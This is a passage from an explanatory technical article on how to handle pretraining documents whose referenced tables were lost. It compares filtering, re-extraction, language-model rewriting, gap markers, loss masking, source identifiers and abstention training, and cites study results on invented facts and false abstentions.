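Developers can change the damaged text before pretraining, or train the model afterwards to point out missing evidence. In the imaginary article on evening walks, the sentence to fix is "As Table 1 shows, the drop was largest in people over 60." The table in this section shows what the model would train on under each remedy.

| Remedy | What the model trains on |
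|---|---|
| Remove the document | Nothing from the page |
| Remove the sentence | The rest of the article |
| Remove the pointer | "The drop was largest in people over 60." |
| Extract the page again | The sentence, followed by the real Table 1 |
| Have a language model rewrite the page | New wording, which may keep the pointer, drop it or add invented figures |
| Add a marker | The sentence, plus a note that Table 1 is missing |
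| Exclude the claim from the loss | The sentence as context, with no reward for predicting it |
| Add a source identifier | The sentence, followed by the name of the page |
| Teach abstention later | The damaged sentence, then examples that reward saying a table is missing |

### Removing documents or sentences

The labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* make it easy to write a filter. Here D is the full dataset and R is what remains:

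```
R = {
  d for d in D
  if d.missing_content.primary != "Missing Referenced Data"
  and d.missing_content.secondary != "Missing Referenced Data"
}
```

*Essential-Web v1.0* includes eight filters for building mathematics, code, medical and science datasets, but none uses the missing-content label. The basic medical filter comes closest because it rejects "Truncated" pages, a type that covers paywalled pages and image galleries. Models trained on the filtered datasets did well on benchmarks, but those results don't show the effect of filtering on missing content.

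Labelling errors would make this filter discard a lot of sound text. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 1,000 documents refer to missing data, and the labelling model flags 18 of them along with 29 sound ones. Removing all 47 lowers the share of damaged documents from 3% to 1.3%. If every document makes 20 factual claims, and each damaged one has one claim that depends on its missing table, the filter deletes 18 unsupported claims and 922 others. Most of the 18 are probably true too, since their authors had the tables.

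The propella-1 labels, which take about 10 GPU-hours per million documents, would be less useful here because they don't detect lost tables. Idahl and colleagues hadn't tested whether filtering on any of their labels improves a trained model, and they call that test the most important next step. They cite Nemotron-CC's finding that standard rule-based filters already remove 18% of high-quality tokens.

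Removing single sentences loses less than removing whole documents. A program could delete any sentence that contains a phrase like "Table 1" if the document has no table. Deleting sentences about earlier exams worked well for radiology reports, but the walking article would lose a true finding about people over 60. Deleting only "As Table 1 shows" would keep the finding. The model would then see fewer references to missing tables, but training would still reward it for guessing "60" and sounding certain.

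Another option is to delete only the claims that a model can't recall. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a method called Recall Rewrite, which does this to the example answers used in fine-tuning. For each claim, the base model answers five questions twice each, and a rewriter removes the claim if the answers don't support it. In one case, all ten answers gave dark matter's share of the universe's matter as 27%, which is its share of matter and energy combined, so the rewriter deleted the correct figure. In another, the model attributed lyrics from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2, and the rewriter replaced the correct answer with a refusal.

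That tradeoff may be sensible in fine-tuning, where the aim is to stop a model from making claims that go beyond what it has learned. It would make little sense in pretraining, because a model trained only on facts it had already learned would learn no new ones.

### Putting the evidence back

The most direct way to repair a lost table is to extract the page again from the original HTML with a better tool. For the article on evening walks, the developer would also have to exempt table rows from the punctuation rule, or the filter would delete Table 1 again.

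Better extraction can be combined with a larger dataset. Li and colleagues also tried keeping every page that survived filtering when extracted by at least one of three tools. This produced up to 71% more text than Resiliparse alone, or 58% more after another round of deduplication, with similar benchmark scores. When several versions of a page survived, one method chose Resiliparse's first, then Trafilatura's, then jusText's. That order helps preserve tables, but a page that survived only in jusText's version would still lack its tables. To preserve evidence, a developer could choose whichever version kept the table, even if it scored slightly worse on quality.

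Recovering a linked study is harder. A program would have to save the link's address before extraction, find an archived copy from about the right date (if one exists), and place its text near the article. Many scientific papers would also fill an entire training sequence by themselves.

Restoring charts would require downloading the images again and training a model that can process them. Even then, the model might not learn what to do when a chart is missing.

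### Whether a rewriter invents the missing table

Some developers now use language models to rewrite web pages so that they have more good training text. The model could remove a reference to a missing table or note that the table is missing. It could also invent results to make the article look complete.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models rewrote patients' accounts of their illnesses in a more clinical style. For two of the patient voices tested, 34% of the rewrites gave an age the patient hadn't mentioned, typically about eight years off. Between 19% and 29% contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the account. The models seem to have added details that clinical cases normally include, and a rewriter might add numbers to a health article in the same way.

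Only 12% of the invented values matched the textbook cases the accounts were based on. The share of rewrites with invented values ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B.

Rates seem to be lower for ordinary pages. For *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), researchers built a dataset of 13.6 million rewritten French medical documents. A language model compared 501 of them with the originals and flagged 9.0% for invented facts. The researchers checked every flagged document and confirmed most of the inventions. When the original had little content or was badly garbled, the rewriter sometimes made up a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

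If the results are similar for general web pages, rewriting all of them could do more harm than good. By the earlier estimate, at most 4% of web pages refer to a lost table, and 9% of these rewrites contained an invented fact. Rewriting only the damaged pages would limit the harm, but the model may be most likely to invent facts on those pages.

Training the rewriter to stay faithful to its source makes its output much more reliable. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested a system that turns documents into questions and answers. Its output was faithful 34.8% of the time before training, 55.0% after training that rewarded only quality, and 96.1% when training also rewarded faithfulness. The team measured faithfulness with its own fine-tuned model, and the reward apparently relied on similar judgements, so the last figure may be somewhat too high.

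Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained small rewriters with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. One reward came from a model that scores text quality on criteria such as coherence. The other three were for staying close to the original's meaning, keeping its structure, and not exceeding 1.25 times its length. The surviving text of the walking article has 42 words, so the limit allows about ten more, enough for an invented figure but hardly for a whole table.

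The rewritten text supported 95% of the originals' key points, and adding it to the training mix raised average benchmark scores by a relative 3.7% to 14.5%. Neither result shows whether the rewrites contain invented evidence. The key-point measure checks whether the original's claims survived, so an invented table wouldn't lower the score. A perfectly faithful rewrite of the damaged article would keep "As Table 1 shows", because that phrase is in the source.

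*Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten text improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%. Its general knowledge score also rose, from 51.3% to 54.3%. Rewriting therefore didn't make the model less accurate overall, but multiple-choice questions like those in TruthfulQA don't test whether the model would cite a nonexistent table in a report.

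A rewriter given the original HTML could copy the real table, which would be safer than asking it to improve text that has already lost the table. Rewriting would still take much more compute than labeling. The French project used about 4,900 GPU-hours for rewriting, or around 360 per million finished documents, while Essential-Web's labels took about 4 per million. The two projects used different hardware and documents of different lengths, but the gap is large enough that developers would probably want to label first and rewrite only selected documents.

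### Marking the gap

A pipeline could mark a lost table instead of replacing it, using a note such as "Table 1 appeared here but is missing from this copy." Each note would add only about a dozen tokens, and a program could place the notes by comparing the extracted text with the HTML. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses a similar idea for summaries of retrieved documents. In one version, a checker compares the summary with its sources and labels unsupported claims instead of deleting them.

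A note in place of Table 1 would come too late to affect the prediction of "60", because the table comes after the sentence that refers to it. A note at the top would come early enough, but training would still reward the model for writing "As Table 1 shows" right after the note. The model could learn that people keep citing tables even when the tables are missing.

Markers might still help by separating damaged documents from intact ones. If every page with a lost table were marked, unmarked pages would nearly always contain the tables they mention. When generating unmarked text, a model trained on these pages would probably be less likely to cite a table without providing it, although it might invent the table.

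Developers could avoid rewarding the claim by excluding it from the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in the unsupported claim and 1 for all others. The claim stays in the context used to predict the next sentence, but training no longer adjusts the model's weights to make the claim itself more likely.

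For the walking article, excluding only "60" would remove the reward for guessing the number but not the reward for writing "As Table 1 shows". Excluding the whole sentence would remove both rewards, but the model would also lose a chance to learn a true finding. Neither option would teach it to say that the table is missing, so its behaviour would depend on what it learned from other documents.

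Developers could combine the two methods by putting a note at the top of the document and excluding both the note and the unsupported claim from the training loss. How well this would work in web-scale pretraining is uncertain. The closest evidence on where to put the note comes from experiments that add a different kind of label, the name of the source document.

### Tying facts to their sources

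In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to name the document it had learned a fact from. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, gave each an identifier, and continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on them. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier, using examples from half the documents, and tested it on the other half.

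When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of the document, mostly failed unless the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

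An identifier at the beginning also made the model's answers less accurate. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model came to depend on seeing an identifier before recalling a fact, and so did worse without one. If a note about a missing table always came first, it might likewise make the other facts in a damaged document harder to recall.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the method to real documents from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and arXiv, with titles as identifiers. Adding a title to the end of each document worked poorly when an answer paraphrased the text or combined several facts, so they had a language model write extra training examples. Some examples named a document and asked about its contents, while others gave an answer and asked for its source. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over adding titles alone.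 Performance was still improving when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original collection, which suggests that good results at web scale would take a great deal of computation.

Both teams allowed their models to cite only identifiers from the training set. This rules out fabricated citations, so the experiments can't show whether training made the models less likely to fabricate them. Huang and colleagues also had a language model write titles for web pages that lacked a usable one. A reader who searched for one of these titles might not find the page.

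A model trained this way might answer a question about evening walks by citing the health article, "Evening walks and blood pressure", rather than the study behind it. A reader who opened the article would find Table 1 and the link to the study, so source identifiers could make the evidence easier to check without restoring it to the training text. The model could still repeat "As Table 1 shows". Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the method's drawbacks by applying the method only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia.

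### Teaching the model to decline

The last option is to leave the pretraining text unchanged and later teach the model to notice when evidence is missing. Ahmed and colleagues developed a two-stage method called TIDE to do this for images.

The contrast stage teaches the model to match questions with the right images. It adjusts only the projector, the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. For each question *q*, training compares the correct image $v_0$ with four wrong ones and minimises

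$$L_1 = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q, v_0)/0.2)}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} \exp(s(q, v_k)/0.2)}$$

where *s* measures the similarity between the question and an image. The loss falls as the correct image scores higher than the others.

The abstention stage then trains small add-on weights in the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with its correct image, with a blank image, with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray, and with one from a different domain. The target is the right answer *a* for the correct image *v*, and a statement $d_u$ declining to answer for each unsuitable image *u*:

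$$L_2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(-\log p(a \mid q, v) - \sum_{u} \log p(d_u \mid q, u)\right)$$

Ahmed and colleagues applied both stages to ten models, training some more than once, for a total of 15 runs. Mirage rates on blank or wrong images fell in every run, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%. The table gives the averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image provided | Measure | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
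|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The main drawback was false abstention, in which the model declined to answer even though it had the right image. Across those four runs the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, reached 44.3%. Developers can adjust the balance afterwards by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

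Most of the benefit seems to come from the abstention stage. The contrast stage alone raised Qwen's mirage rate to 72.6%. On MMStar, a set of questions from outside the training data, the abstention stage alone cut the mirage rate from 38.0% to 7.3%, and both stages together cut it to 5.2%.

To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the abstention stage for Qwen with different training data.

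| Training examples | Mirages | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0% |
| Correct images and unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Correct, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Correct, blank and randomly chosen wrong images | 5.8% | 24.0% |

To learn to detect a wrong image, the model needed examples with the same question and only the image changed. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about a valid image did not teach it to do this. The wrong images didn't have to be carefully chosen, and using the same refusal every time worked about as well as varying the wording.

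TIDE also seems to work when a prompt discourages caveats, which matters because GPT-5.2 had problems with strict answer formats. An instruction to answer directly raised the model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9% before TIDE, but only from 13.9% to 15.6% after it.

A developer could use the same approach for tables. A program could take intact documents and pair each question with its real table, no table, a table from a similar report, and a table from an unrelated report. The model would learn to answer only when given the right table. Training with evidence removed has already worked for fact-checking, and creating a few thousand examples would cost far less than rewriting billions of pages. The image results suggest the hardest case would be a similar but wrong table, such as one from last year's edition of the same report.

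This training would help most when a user asks about missing evidence. It might help less when a model writing a report adds "As Table 3 shows" unprompted, because there is no question to decline. To prevent that, the examples would also have to include reports written without any data, with rewards for leaving out references to tables the model hasn't seen or produced.
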